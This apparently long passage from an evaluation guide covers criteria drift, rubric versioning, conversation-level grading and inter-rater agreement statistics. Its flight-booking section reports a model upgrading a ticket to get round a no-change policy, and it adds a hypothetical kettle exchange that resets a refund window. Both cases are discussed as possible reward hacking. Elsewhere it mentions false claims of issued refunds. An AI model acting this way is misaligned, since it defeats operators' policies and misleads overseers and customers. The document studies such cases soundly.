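A study of nine volunteers in one short session can show that criteria drift, but not whether the drift ends. Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. They compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep raising new questions about the law. The comparison is reasonable, but no participant graded for long enough to test it. Some later work starts from the finding that criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes tools that make users state their criteria upfront, and presents one that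 derives criteria from the outputs. It adds that discovering criteria is not enough, since a scoring rule has to cover every input.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. They tested both tools on summaries of 84 medical conversations and descriptions of 100 Amazon products, all written by GPT-3.5. They graded every output themselves and chose the criteria for EvalGen. In the table, coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they fail.

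| Task | Tool | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
| Medical conversations | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical conversations | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |

On the product descriptions, the human-chosen set had fewer than half as many checks but caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs, compared with 24 for the larger set. On the medical task, the human-chosen set was smaller but no better at catching errors. Even the better product checks wrongly failed about 20 of 51 good descriptions, too many for most uses. The comparison supports having a person choose the criteria, although the tools also select their checks by different methods, which may account for some of the gain. It doesn't show whether that person should choose before or after reading the outputs, because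 both sets of EvalGen criteria came from a team that had already graded all of them.

### Learning from the outputs or overfitting to them

A criterion that changes after someone reads outputs may have changed for the worse. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay users who had sought help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice or one for a hint on a half-solved equation. They first saw only the request, then revised and added criteria after reading replies from three models. Five LLMs did the same exercise.

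Some of the criteria added after reading the replies corrected real faults. When a reply recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled both out. Other additions mostly described what the replies already did. One reply opened by saying that a product was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then required replies to give that verdict "right away". Before reading any replies, the dietitians had written no criteria about layout or about how easy a reply was to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about layout and 4.2 about ease of understanding. The criteria from experts, lay users and models also became more alike in the second round, because all three groups were reacting to the same features. The models' new criteria restated what the replies contained and did not address what was missing or wrong.

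Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much resembles overfitting, where a model fits a set of examples so closely that it fails on new ones. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and return later, if the budget allows, to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute criteria during ordinary usability tests, and LLMs would draft basic checks from the request alone. They have not tried this workflow in practice or tested whether criteria from any of these sources lead to more reliable scores.

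To support their positions, Szymanski and colleagues cite advice that teachers should write a rubric before reading students' work, while Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that instructors revise their rubrics as they mark. Both can be true, because some criteria depend on outputs much more than others. The dietitians could set limits on added sugar from the request alone. The retailer can take its deadline rule from its policy, but without seeing outputs it would probably not have thought of the repeated question about the order number.

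Practical advice divides along similar lines. Husain and Shankar (2025), the latter of whom also led the EvalGen study, answer "Generally no" to the question in their title, *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, because nobody can predict how an LLM will fail. They advise teams to write evaluators for errors they have found, though constraints known in advance, such as never mentioning competitors, can have evaluators from the start. Anthropic recommends building evaluations before an agent can pass them, because two engineers may read the same specification differently. The two positions overlap, since Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures.

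### Trying a new criterion on fresh outputs

A team can tell learning from overfitting by testing the new criterion on outputs that were not used to write it. Suppose the retailer's graders read 40 conversations and propose two additions. One is "Does not ask for information that the customer has already given." The other, inspired by a single crisp reply, is "Gives the deadline in the first sentence." The team then draws 100 new conversations. Graders who have not seen the first batch or the proposals mark whether each reply is fit to send, and other graders apply the two criteria.

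Say the first group of graders rejects 20 replies. They reject 12 of the 15 replies that repeat a question, so this criterion identifies something that other people also consider a fault. They reject 10 of the 50 replies that give the deadline after the first sentence, and also 10 of the 50 that give it in the first sentence. The second criterion therefore has no relation to their judgment, and the team should drop it.

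The test catches a criterion that fits only a few replies, but not a standard that graders have relaxed to match the system's outputs. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" would probably have been just as comfortable with the relaxed rule on the next 100 tweets, because the same model would have processed them. Whether the relaxed rule is acceptable depends on what the names will be used for. Similarly, the retailer's rubric fails "You have 30 days from delivery", but graders may begin to accept it after reading it 50 times. A fresh sample will contain many more such replies, though the reason for failing them will not have changed.

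An attempt to automate the process ran into a similar difficulty. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write rubrics for spreadsheet tasks and revise them after comparing attempted solutions. Their example is a request to add a column of totals. A rubric that checks the label and the sums looks complete until one attempt uses live formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, which won't update if someone changes the data.

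On real tasks, the rubrics from Hasanbeig and colleagues passed 29.5 percent of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6 percent for rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original spreadsheet. The revisions do not explain this gap. The rubrics did about as well before revision, because the model that wrote them had better instructions and could see the correct changes. Revisions based on attempts by three different models looked more useful. LLM reviewers audited 19 of these and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. The harmful revisions included one that accepted a mistake all three models had made. Hasanbeig and colleagues checked the revisions on the same outputs that had prompted them, and they acknowledge that this does not demonstrate a gain on new outputs.

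### The flight-booking case

Sometimes an output reveals that the rubric's writers had not decided what they wanted. The benchmark τ2-bench, from the company Sierra, has a model play an airline's customer service agent. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy flight. The airline does not allow this, so the benchmark passes only a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model found that the policy let any passenger change cabin, and let passengers in the higher cabins change flights, so it upgraded the ticket first and then moved the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

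Anthropic's documents differ in tone about the case. Its guide to evaluations says that the model found a better solution for the user. The launch announcement calls the solution legitimate, but grants that in other contexts such a move could count as reward hacking (gaming the rules). The system card, a technical report about the model, describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It also reports that the behavior disappeared when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a changed flight.

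The retailer could easily face a similar case. Suppose it accepts exchanges for 60 days but gives refunds for only 30. A customer asks for a refund on day 40. The assistant exchanges her kettle for an identical one, which starts a new 30-day refund period, and then refunds the new kettle. A grader who admires this might add "or finds another permitted route" to the rubric, while one who is alarmed might add "does not get around the refund limit". Graders can't settle this by reading more replies. Whoever owns the returns policy has to say what the 30-day limit is for, and probably rewrite the policy as well as the rubric.

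Such decisions can change which system looks better. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed this problem and several others, and reported both sets of scores:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The two newer models were level on the original tasks but about ten points apart on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to slightly ahead. A skeptic would note that Anthropic had revised a test on which its newest model was losing points, and that this model gained the most. Anthropic also published the original scores, sent its fixes to the benchmark's owners and advised against using the airline section to compare models. Sierra has since adopted a broad set of outside fixes to the tasks.

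### Drafting, revising and freezing

Criteria drift means that a team cannot expect to finish a rubric before anyone reads an output. It can still finish one before the scores that decide something, such as whether to launch the assistant, which of two versions to keep or whether to trust an LLM judge. Scores from before that point are only working notes. For the retailer, the steps would be:

1. **Draft from purpose and policy.** The people responsible for returns write down what the assistant is for and which rules it must follow, before they see any replies. This gives them something to compare later changes with.
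2. **Read a sample of real outputs.** Twenty is a reasonable start but will miss a lot. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of replies, a random sample of *n* misses it completely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in one reply out of 20, that is 36 percent with 20 replies and 8 percent with 50.
3. **Revise.** Next to each change, the team records the reply that prompted it and a reason based on the purpose or the policy. "The graders liked it" is not enough.
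4. **Freeze the rubric and number the version.** The version covers the wording, anchors, rulings and weights. Graders who find a problem write it down and carry on with the rubric as it stands.
5. **Grade a fresh sample.** The replies from step 2 shaped the rubric, so good results on them prove little. If the fresh sample exposes a serious gap, the team revises again and draws another sample.
6. **Reopen only on stated triggers.** The team lists these in advance: a change in policy, a new model or ability in the assistant, a reply that the rubric cannot decide or plainly gets wrong, or complaints about replies that passed.
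7. **Regrade old items when a criterion changes.** Otherwise scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

A disappointing score is deliberately not one of the triggers, because a team that reopens its rubric after every bad result can eventually revise its way to a good one. A bad score is still a reason to read the replies, since a task that no attempt ever passes is usually broken, according to Anthropic's guide. But the reason for reopening the rubric has to be something the team finds in the replies.

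Adding a trigger for a new model follows from Shankar and colleagues' point that any change to the system can cause more drift. Freezing the criteria has limits for the same reason. Version 1.0 is a standard for the retailer's current assistant, and a much more capable one may produce replies that nobody considered when writing that standard.

### Old scores under a new version

Suppose that in March, 180 of 200 replies pass under version 1.0, or 90 percent. The retailer then adds the criterion about repeated questions and calls the result version 1.1. In April, 170 of 200 replies pass under the new version, or 85 percent, which is 5 points lower than in March. But when the team regrades the March replies under version 1.1, only 140 pass, or 70 percent, so the assistant has improved by 15 points under the same criteria.

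Regrading takes less work if each criterion has its own verdict, because graders need to revisit only the criterion that changed. They can skip replies that already failed it if the team has made it stricter, or replies that already passed if the team has relaxed it. They should also read some of the replies whose verdicts changed. The automated system in *RubricArmor* (2026) grades the same answer under the old and new criteria, and instructs its reviewing model that a changed verdict alone does not prove that the revision works. The reply may have failed the new criterion for the wrong reason, or the criterion may now exclude valid answers.

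If an LLM judge does the scoring, the version number should cover its prompt and model too. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge. One of its tests keeps the judge model and the 0-to-4 scale the same but makes the scoring prompt harsher, to imitate an unannounced update. A retailer with no record of such an edit would see scores fall and start looking for the fault in its assistant.

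Some public benchmarks already work this way. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of AI agents, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1 instead of quietly replacing version 2.0. It published the accuracy of representative agents on both versions, and the largest gain was 12.1 percent. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the predecessor of the airline test reports known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks. Princeton keeps the original and cleaned sets under separate names so readers can tell which set a score refers to.

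## Judging a turn, a conversation or a whole session

Graders apply the retailer's rubric to single replies, but its newest criterion is "Does not ask for information that the customer has already given". A grader who sees only "What is your order number?" cannot tell whether the customer has already given it. The team therefore has to decide how much of the record each verdict covers, and that choice can change whether the assistant appears to perform well.

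A turn is one user message with the system's reply. A conversation is one continuous series of turns. A session is everything a user does to reach one goal, which may include several conversations and steps outside the chat. For the customer with the leaking kettle, the session begins when she asks how long she has to return it. It continues as she fills in the returns form, sends the parcel and perhaps starts a second chat about a missing refund, and it ends when she gets the refund or gives up.

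Tool makers often use "session" for something smaller. Datadog's monitoring product groups interactions that share an identifier, such as those in one chat, and treats the session as complete after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the LLM judge never sees later messages (*Session-Level Evaluations*, Datadog manual). If the customer comes back on Thursday to ask where her money is, her question will not lower the score for Monday's chat. Takeda, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a session in *CIRCLED*, an image-search dataset, as one sequence of queries for one picture. To grade sessions in the wider sense, the retailer has to join its chats, calls and payments itself, probably by order number.

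### Success criteria for the refund assistant

| Unit | Criterion | What the grader needs | When a verdict is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | States the correct refund deadline | The reply, the messages before it and the order record | At once |
| Conversation | Settles the customer's request | The whole exchange and the refund database | When the exchange ends |
| Conversation | Contradicts no earlier reply, except to correct it openly | The whole exchange | When the exchange ends |
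| Session | The refund reaches the customer | Payment records | Days or weeks later |
| Session | The customer does not have to come back about the same refund | Later chats, calls and emails | After a fixed wait, say 30 days |

A conversation can fail even though every turn passes. Suppose the customer asks for her money back. The assistant gives the right deadline, tells her where to find the form, explains how to pack the kettle and apologizes about the tablecloth throughout. Each reply meets the turn criteria, but she leaves without a refund that the assistant could have issued itself. Conversely, an assistant that says April 20 and corrects this to April 2 in its next reply has failed one turn but may still settle the request.

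A session's outcome depends partly on things outside the assistant's control. The conversation may go well, but the warehouse may then lose the parcel. Or the assistant may fail and the customer may phone a member of staff who refunds her, so the session succeeds but the assistant deserves no credit. A customer who never comes back may have received her refund or may have given up, so the retailer should count her silence as success only if the payment record shows the refund. The same ambiguity affects sessions per user, which many companies track.

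### Ten turns at 95 percent each

If each of an assistant's replies has a 95 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, a ten-turn conversation has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of being free of error. A team that reports 95 percent accuracy per turn may not realize that about four in ten of its ten-turn conversations contain a mistake.

Real errors are not independent, and the share of error-free conversations depends heavily on how they cluster. Say the assistant opens the wrong order in one ten-turn conversation out of 20, gets every reply in it wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Turn accuracy is still 95 percent, but now 95 percent of conversations are error-free. If the same number of errors is spread out with at most one per conversation, half of all conversations contain one. Turn accuracy of 95 percent is therefore compatible with anywhere from 50 to 95 percent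 of ten-turn conversations being error-free.

Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) measured some of this clustering in *ToolTurns*. They gave nine models 2,620 problems, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the nine, resolved 69.6 percent of individual requests but all three requests in only 39.8 percent of dialogues. If its successes had been independent, it would have resolved all three in about 34 percent of dialogues (0.696³), so successes tended to occur together. Gholami and colleagues suggest this could be because some problems are harder than others, or because an agent that finds the right tool early keeps succeeding.

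All nine models also scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening request. The drop may come from the judging method rather than from models doing worse in long conversations. The judge saw only the evidence that the agent had gathered for the current request, so it could fail an answer that correctly reused information from an earlier request. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how often this happened.

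Errors also differ in seriousness. If the assistant misspells the customer's name, she still gets her refund. But a false "I've issued your refund" in the last reply can make the conversation fail after nine good turns, because she will stop asking. The 60 percent figure therefore estimates how many conversations have no errors, and is a poor guide to how many succeed.

### What the assistant said and what the database records

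Anthropic uses "transcript" for the full record of an attempt and "outcome" for the final state of the environment. A booking agent may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A grader applying the retailer's third criterion, "Claims no action that the assistant did not take", compares the transcript with the outcome.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test that judges agents by outcome. One model plays a customer, and another plays a service agent with a written policy and tools for reading and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the end state that annotators marked as correct, and checks that the agent's replies contained any required information. It doesn't otherwise grade the agent's wording.

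In that first version, only the agent could act on the records. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk the customer through some steps. Performance dropped significantly when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent still succeeds at the airline and retail tasks only if the database is correct and the agent has communicated all essential information. Sierra added banking tasks to the series in March 2026. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement says these measure whether the agent made the right changes, such as freezing a card, not how convincing the conversation sounded.

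Yao and colleagues treat passing an end-state check as necessary but not sufficient for a good result. An agent could, for example, refund the right amount to someone whose identity it never checked. Anthropic's sample refund test therefore also requires calls to verify the customer's identity and send a confirmation, and it caps the conversation at ten turns. Requiring specific steps, however, may fail an agent that found another acceptable route. An end-state check also assumes that the annotators chose the right end state, which was disputed in the flight-booking case.

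For the retailer, "refund processed" in the database is itself only a prediction about the session. The bank can still reject the payment.

### Succeeding every time

A model's behavior varies between runs, so one successful attempt does not show that the next customer with the same problem will fare as well. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75 percent of trials, so the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, which here is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard the bad attempts, but the retailer's customers each get one attempt, so pass^k is the better guide for them.

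The arithmetic resembles the ten-turn example, except that the probabilities multiply over repetitions of a whole task instead of steps within one conversation. Benchmarks calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, which can give a very different number from raising the average success rate to the power k. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is 75 percent. Its pass^3 is about 56 percent, while cubing the average would give about 42 percent.

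When the banking tasks came out, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5 percent on the first try and 9.3 percent on all four of four tries, according to Sierra. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all four tries only 0.4 percent of the time. The model must have passed a minority of tasks fairly reliably and most of the others almost never. A retailer with similar results should find out which kinds of request fail repeatedly, and could send those to its staff.

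### Reaching the right result without asking

Suppose a customer bought two kettles last month and asks for a refund on "the kettle". The assistant guesses which one, happens to be right and issues the refund. The database is correct and the customer is content, but the assistant may guess wrong with the next customer.

Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SCICONVBENCH*, built a benchmark that separates these two kinds of success. They wrote 1,142 requests for help in setting up problems in computational science, each with information missing or with parts that contradict each other. A model may ask a simulated user one question per turn, and then writes a final specification of the task. An LLM judge makes three yes/no checks:

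- whether the specification resolves every planted problem;
- whether it keeps to what the user intended;
- whether the model raised each problem with the user.

The final resolution rate is the share of cases that pass the first two checks, and the conversation-grounded rate is the share that also pass the third. Across five models, the grounded rate was lower by an average of 8.2 percentage points when information was missing and 14.7 points when the request contradicted itself. In the most extreme result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 31.5 percent of a set of contradictory mathematical problems but did not properly raise the contradiction in any of them.

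The grounded rate cannot exceed the final rate because it adds a condition, so only the size of the gap between them is informative. The measured gap depends on the main judge, which has some trouble recognizing grounding. On an 80-case sample, it agreed with a human rater 87.5 percent of the time about final resolution and 71.2 percent of the time about grounded resolution.

Somasekharan and colleagues object to silent repairs because nobody can audit an assumption the model never mentioned. In a refund conversation, though, a customer who owns one kettle would find "Which kettle?" irritating, and the retailer's fifth criterion already penalizes needless questions. A reasonable rule is that the assistant must ask when the records allow more than one reading and the action is hard to reverse, and may otherwise state its assumption: "I'm refunding the steel kettle from March 3."

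### Criteria learned from labeled conversations

The retailer wrote its conversation criteria by hand. Several research teams have instead tried to extract such criteria from conversations already labeled good or bad.

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) presents SPUR, a method that starts from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation and lists up to three signs that the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. A typical sign of dissatisfaction is a user who keeps rephrasing the same question. GPT-4 then condenses these lists, batch by batch, into a short rubric for satisfaction and another for dissatisfaction, and scores new conversations against both.

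Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RUBICON* that SPUR relies on what users reveal in their messages, and many reveal little, so they looked for signs of progress on the task. Their data was 100 conversations between programmers and a debugging assistant, which two engineers had labeled by whether the assistant gave concrete help. GPT-4, prompted with a description of the debugging task, wrote many criteria, and an algorithm kept those that best separated the good conversations from the bad. On the half of the data held back for testing, RUBICON could label 84 percent of conversations with a precision above 0.9, meaning that more than nine labels in ten were right, compared with 28 percent for SPUR.

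The advantage over human editing was smaller. An engineer took the criteria that Lin's team had published for Bing's chatbot and replaced seven with ones about debugging. The edited list classified 76 percent of the test conversations correctly, the same share as RUBICON, but could label fewer of them with high confidence. The comparison used only 50 test conversations from one product, so it shows little more than that criteria should mention the task. For the retailer, a list edited by somebody who knows the returns desk might do nearly as well as an automated search.

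Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) suggest that criteria for whole conversations may also transfer badly to single messages. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* introduced their system, PRAISE, which predicts whether a user is satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied at each message. An LLM proposes criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly" and writes sample messages for each. PRAISE then measures how closely a real message resembles the samples, and a simple statistical model turns these similarities into a prediction. On three collections of dialogues, PRAISE reached macro F1 scores of 57.3, 63.2 and 63.9 out of 100, compared with 36.4, 32.1 and 42.3 for SPUR. The test was somewhat unfair to SPUR, which has no neutral verdict, so the researchers had to add one by treating a middle band of its scores as neutral.

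Satisfaction with even a single turn differs from person to person. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 assistant turns that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 during tasks such as planning trips and recipes. LLM judges given no information about the user correlated with the ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. A judge given a summary of the same user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36. Most of the comparison used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the participants were Chinese speakers, many of them students, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or users. A stronger judge did better on a subset, but its correlation was still only 0.42.

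These results limit what the retailer can expect from a shared rubric on tone, because some customers want a one-line answer and others want every step. They matter less for grading whether the deadline is correct, since it is April 2 whatever the customer prefers.

### A rightful refusal and a pleasant failure

A man who bought a toaster 45 days ago has changed his mind and demands a refund, typing in capital letters. The policy allows refunds within 30 days, so the assistant refuses, explains why and tells him how to appeal. He calls the assistant useless and leaves.

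Every reply was right, but the criteria for the conversation and the session need repair. The rubric should, for example, count a request as settled when the customer has what the policy allows or clearly understands that he will get nothing and why. The criterion "The refund reaches the customer" should add "if the policy grants one." If the customer writes again to complain, this should count against the assistant only if he asks something that the first conversation should have answered. His thumbs-down accurately reflects his mood, but a method such as SPUR could learn from it to treat refusing refunds as a fault.

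A database check alone has a different problem with refusals, because the correct end state is no change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) ran an agent that does nothing on the original τ-bench, and it passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail ones. If the retailer's refusal test checks only that the refund table is unchanged, an assistant that never answers will pass. The test also has to check that the reply gives the decision and the correct reason.

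The opposite case is a warm, fluent conversation that doesn't solve the user's problem. Gholami and colleagues had an LLM judge score each dialogue for qualities such as consistency and efficiency, separately from whether the agent resolved the requests. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall quality score of the nine models but the second-lowest success rate, at 56.3 percent. On one problem it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests. The two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.23. With nine models that estimate is imprecise, and both scores came from LLM judges, but a plausible explanation is that a few tidy steps and a well-written answer get a high quality score whether or not the user got what they asked for.

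Gratitude is no better as evidence. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a customer learns that the dates he wants are unavailable, declines to try others and says thank you. PRAISE predicts that he is satisfied, and his thanks are the strongest reason in its output. At the retailer, a customer who reads "I've issued your refund" will probably thank the assistant even if no refund exists, and only the database would reveal the failure. Datadog's sample prompt tells the judge to consider whether the conversation leaves the user satisfied, and this customer is satisfied when it ends.

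People can also disagree about what a conversation was for. hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* describes an assistant that asks an employee for feedback on a colleague. He replies that he has none, and the assistant says "No problem!" and invites him to share any later. *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* marks this conversation as a fail, partly because the assistant never asked why he had no feedback. That is fair if the purpose is to collect feedback for managers. But the conversation was short and polite, which may have been all the employee wanted.

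### Which level decides a release

The same notes recommend asking one pass/fail question about each conversation, "Did this conversation achieve its intended outcome?", with domain experts helping to decide. Somebody still has to decide whose intention counts. At the retailer, the owner of the returns policy should again do this, because choosing whether to judge a turn, a conversation or a session means choosing which failures the business will accept. Engineers can advise on which records exist.

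It makes sense to base release decisions for this assistant on conversation scores, with the database check included. Turn scores can be high even when a customer's request was never settled, and session results arrive weeks later and partly reflect the work of the warehouse and the bank. A single wrong deadline or false claim about a refund should still block a release. After the launch, session results can be used to test the conversation criteria. If customers whose conversations passed keep coming back about missing refunds, the criteria have left something out.

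When a conversation is marked as failed, the team knows that something went wrong but not where. Wang and colleagues make this point in favor of turn scores, and add that an overall score can dilute the few turns that determined the user's experience. Graders can mark the first turn that failed in each bad conversation. That turn matters most because later errors often follow from it. Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound. If 26 of 40 failed conversations first go wrong where the assistant looks up the order, the team should start by fixing the lookup. If a conversation failed but none of its turns did, the assistant probably left out a step. For example, it may have explained the returns form but never issued the refund.

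To test a repair, the team can replay a failed conversation up to the faulty turn and have the old and new versions of the assistant each write the next reply. Wang and colleagues compare models this way, holding the earlier turns fixed. The comparison isolates the change and requires only one new reply from each version, but it doesn't show how the conversation would continue. The retailer would still need to run complete conversations to find out whether the corrected lookup leads to more refunds.

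## Measuring agreement between human graders

Before the retailer relies on verdicts about conversations, it needs to know how much they depend on the grader. Two graders therefore read the same 100 conversations, without conferring, and mark each one pass or fail on "Settles the customer's request". They give the same verdict on 85, but 85 percent agreement means little by itself. If the first grader passed 92 of the conversations, a colleague who passed all 100 without reading them would agree with her on 92, which is more than the second grader did after reading them all.

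### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960. His coefficient, kappa, compares the agreement that two graders reached with the agreement they could expect if each had kept the same pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The numerator is how much their agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

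In Case A, the assistant is new and fails about half the time:

| Case A | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| First grader fails | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

By chance, both graders would pass a conversation with probability 0.53 × 0.52 and fail it with probability 0.47 × 0.48, so pₑ, the sum of the two, is 0.501. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501), or about 0.70.

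In Case B, the assistant has improved and failures are rare. The graders still split on 15 conversations:

| Case B | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 84 | 8 | 92 |
| First grader fails | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Now pₑ is 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09, or 0.844, so the observed agreement of 0.85 is barely above chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844), or about 0.04. For the colleague who passes everything, pₒ and pₑ are equal, so kappa is exactly 0.

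The low kappa in Case B reflects a real problem. Together the two graders failed 16 conversations, but they both failed only one of them, and chance alone would produce 0.7 on average. An engineer who asked each grader which conversations to fix would get two almost unrelated lists. The 85 percent agreement is also informative, because two graders who tossed coins would have a kappa near 0 too but would agree on only about 50 conversations. The graders in Case B at least agree that most conversations are fine, and their pass rates of 92 and 91 percent would lead to the same overall conclusion.

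Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If the graders had agreed on three failures instead of one, and on 82 passes, raw agreement would still be 85 percent, but kappa would rise to 0.20.

Statisticians have known about this since 1990, when Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described tables with high agreement and low kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example with 90 percent agreement and a kappa of −0.05. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on each verdict separately. For failures, this is twice the number of items both graders failed, divided by the total number of "fail" verdicts they gave. Agreement on failures is 84 percent in Case A and 12 percent in Case B, while agreement on passes is 86 percent and 92 percent. These numbers are easier to explain to a manager than kappa, and they show which verdict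 has the low agreement.

### The skew problem in two 2026 papers

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM extract and summarize legal issues from Italian tax rulings, and two tax law experts scored the results from 1 to 5. When scoring the form of 28 summaries, the experts gave identical scores 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point. But kappa was −0.11, while Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed for skewed scores, was 0.98.

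Piccioli and colleagues conclude that AC2 gives the more faithful picture, but the experts' scores show that they agreed the summaries were good without ever agreeing on which were less than perfect. Their mean scores of 4.86 and 4.93 are possible only if one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two a 4, and every other score was a 5. Since their scores differed on six summaries, no summary got a 4 from both. With so few low scores, chance alone would usually produce no overlap, so the data can't show whether the experts would recognize a weak summary. On the use of legal language, where the scores varied a little more, kappa reached 0.74 when calculated with partial credit for near misses.

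*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Raters scored AI models that process satellite and map data. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet the reported kappa is 0.00 for both. The first zero follows from the formula if one rater gave every model the same score. The second must be a convention, because when raters agree on everything, kappa is 1 if their scores vary and undefined (zero divided by zero) if every score is the same. A team that gets a kappa of 0.00 should check the table of ratings before it blames the graders.

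Verdicts on a working assistant will normally be skewed in this way. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa starts to mislead when the more common verdict reaches about 60 percent. Most products pass far more often than that.

### Choosing a coefficient

Kappa covers only two graders and treats all disagreements as equally bad. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, sorts the alternatives by the type of data and the number of graders. For the retailer, the choice would look like this:

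| What the labels look like | Coefficient | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, both label every item, unordered verdicts | Cohen's kappa | Low when nearly everything passes |
| Three or more graders, the same number for each item | Fleiss' kappa | The same |
| Two graders, ordered scale | Weighted kappa | Depends on the weights |
| Any number of graders, some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Low when nearly everything passes |
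| Numerical scores, perhaps averaged over graders | Intraclass correlation | Has several versions |
| Failures are rare | Gwet's AC1, or AC2 for ordered scales | High even if graders fail different items |

Weighted kappa suits a tone scale from 1 to 5 because a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Linear weights count the second disagreement four times as much as the first, and quadratic weights count it 16 times as much. In one part of the satellite study, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912, and every disagreement was between levels 2 and 3. If the retailer passed replies from level 3 upward, the same pattern would mean that every disagreement was about whether a reply passed, so it should also calculate plain kappa for the pass/fail verdicts.

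Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In Case B, the graders disagree on 15 percent of conversations, so Dₒ is 0.15. Their 200 verdicts include 183 passes and 17 failures, and two verdicts drawn at random from that pool differ 15.6 percent of the time, so Dₑ is 0.156. Alpha is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.156, or 0.04, the same as kappa to two decimals. If the retailer has five graders and sends each conversation to whichever two or three are free, alpha can use all the labels, while Cohen's kappa would need a separate calculation for every pair. Alpha can also handle ordered scales and measurements by using a different definition of distance.

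The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the items, rather than from differences between graders or random error. Suppose one grader scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The version that measures consistency is 1, because the graders rank and space the replies identically, while the version that measures absolute agreement is 0.77. A retailer with a pass mark needs the version for absolute agreement. It also has to choose whether to report the reliability of one grader's score or of an average over several graders. The average is usually more reliable, but its reliability is the wrong figure to report if only one person will score each reply.

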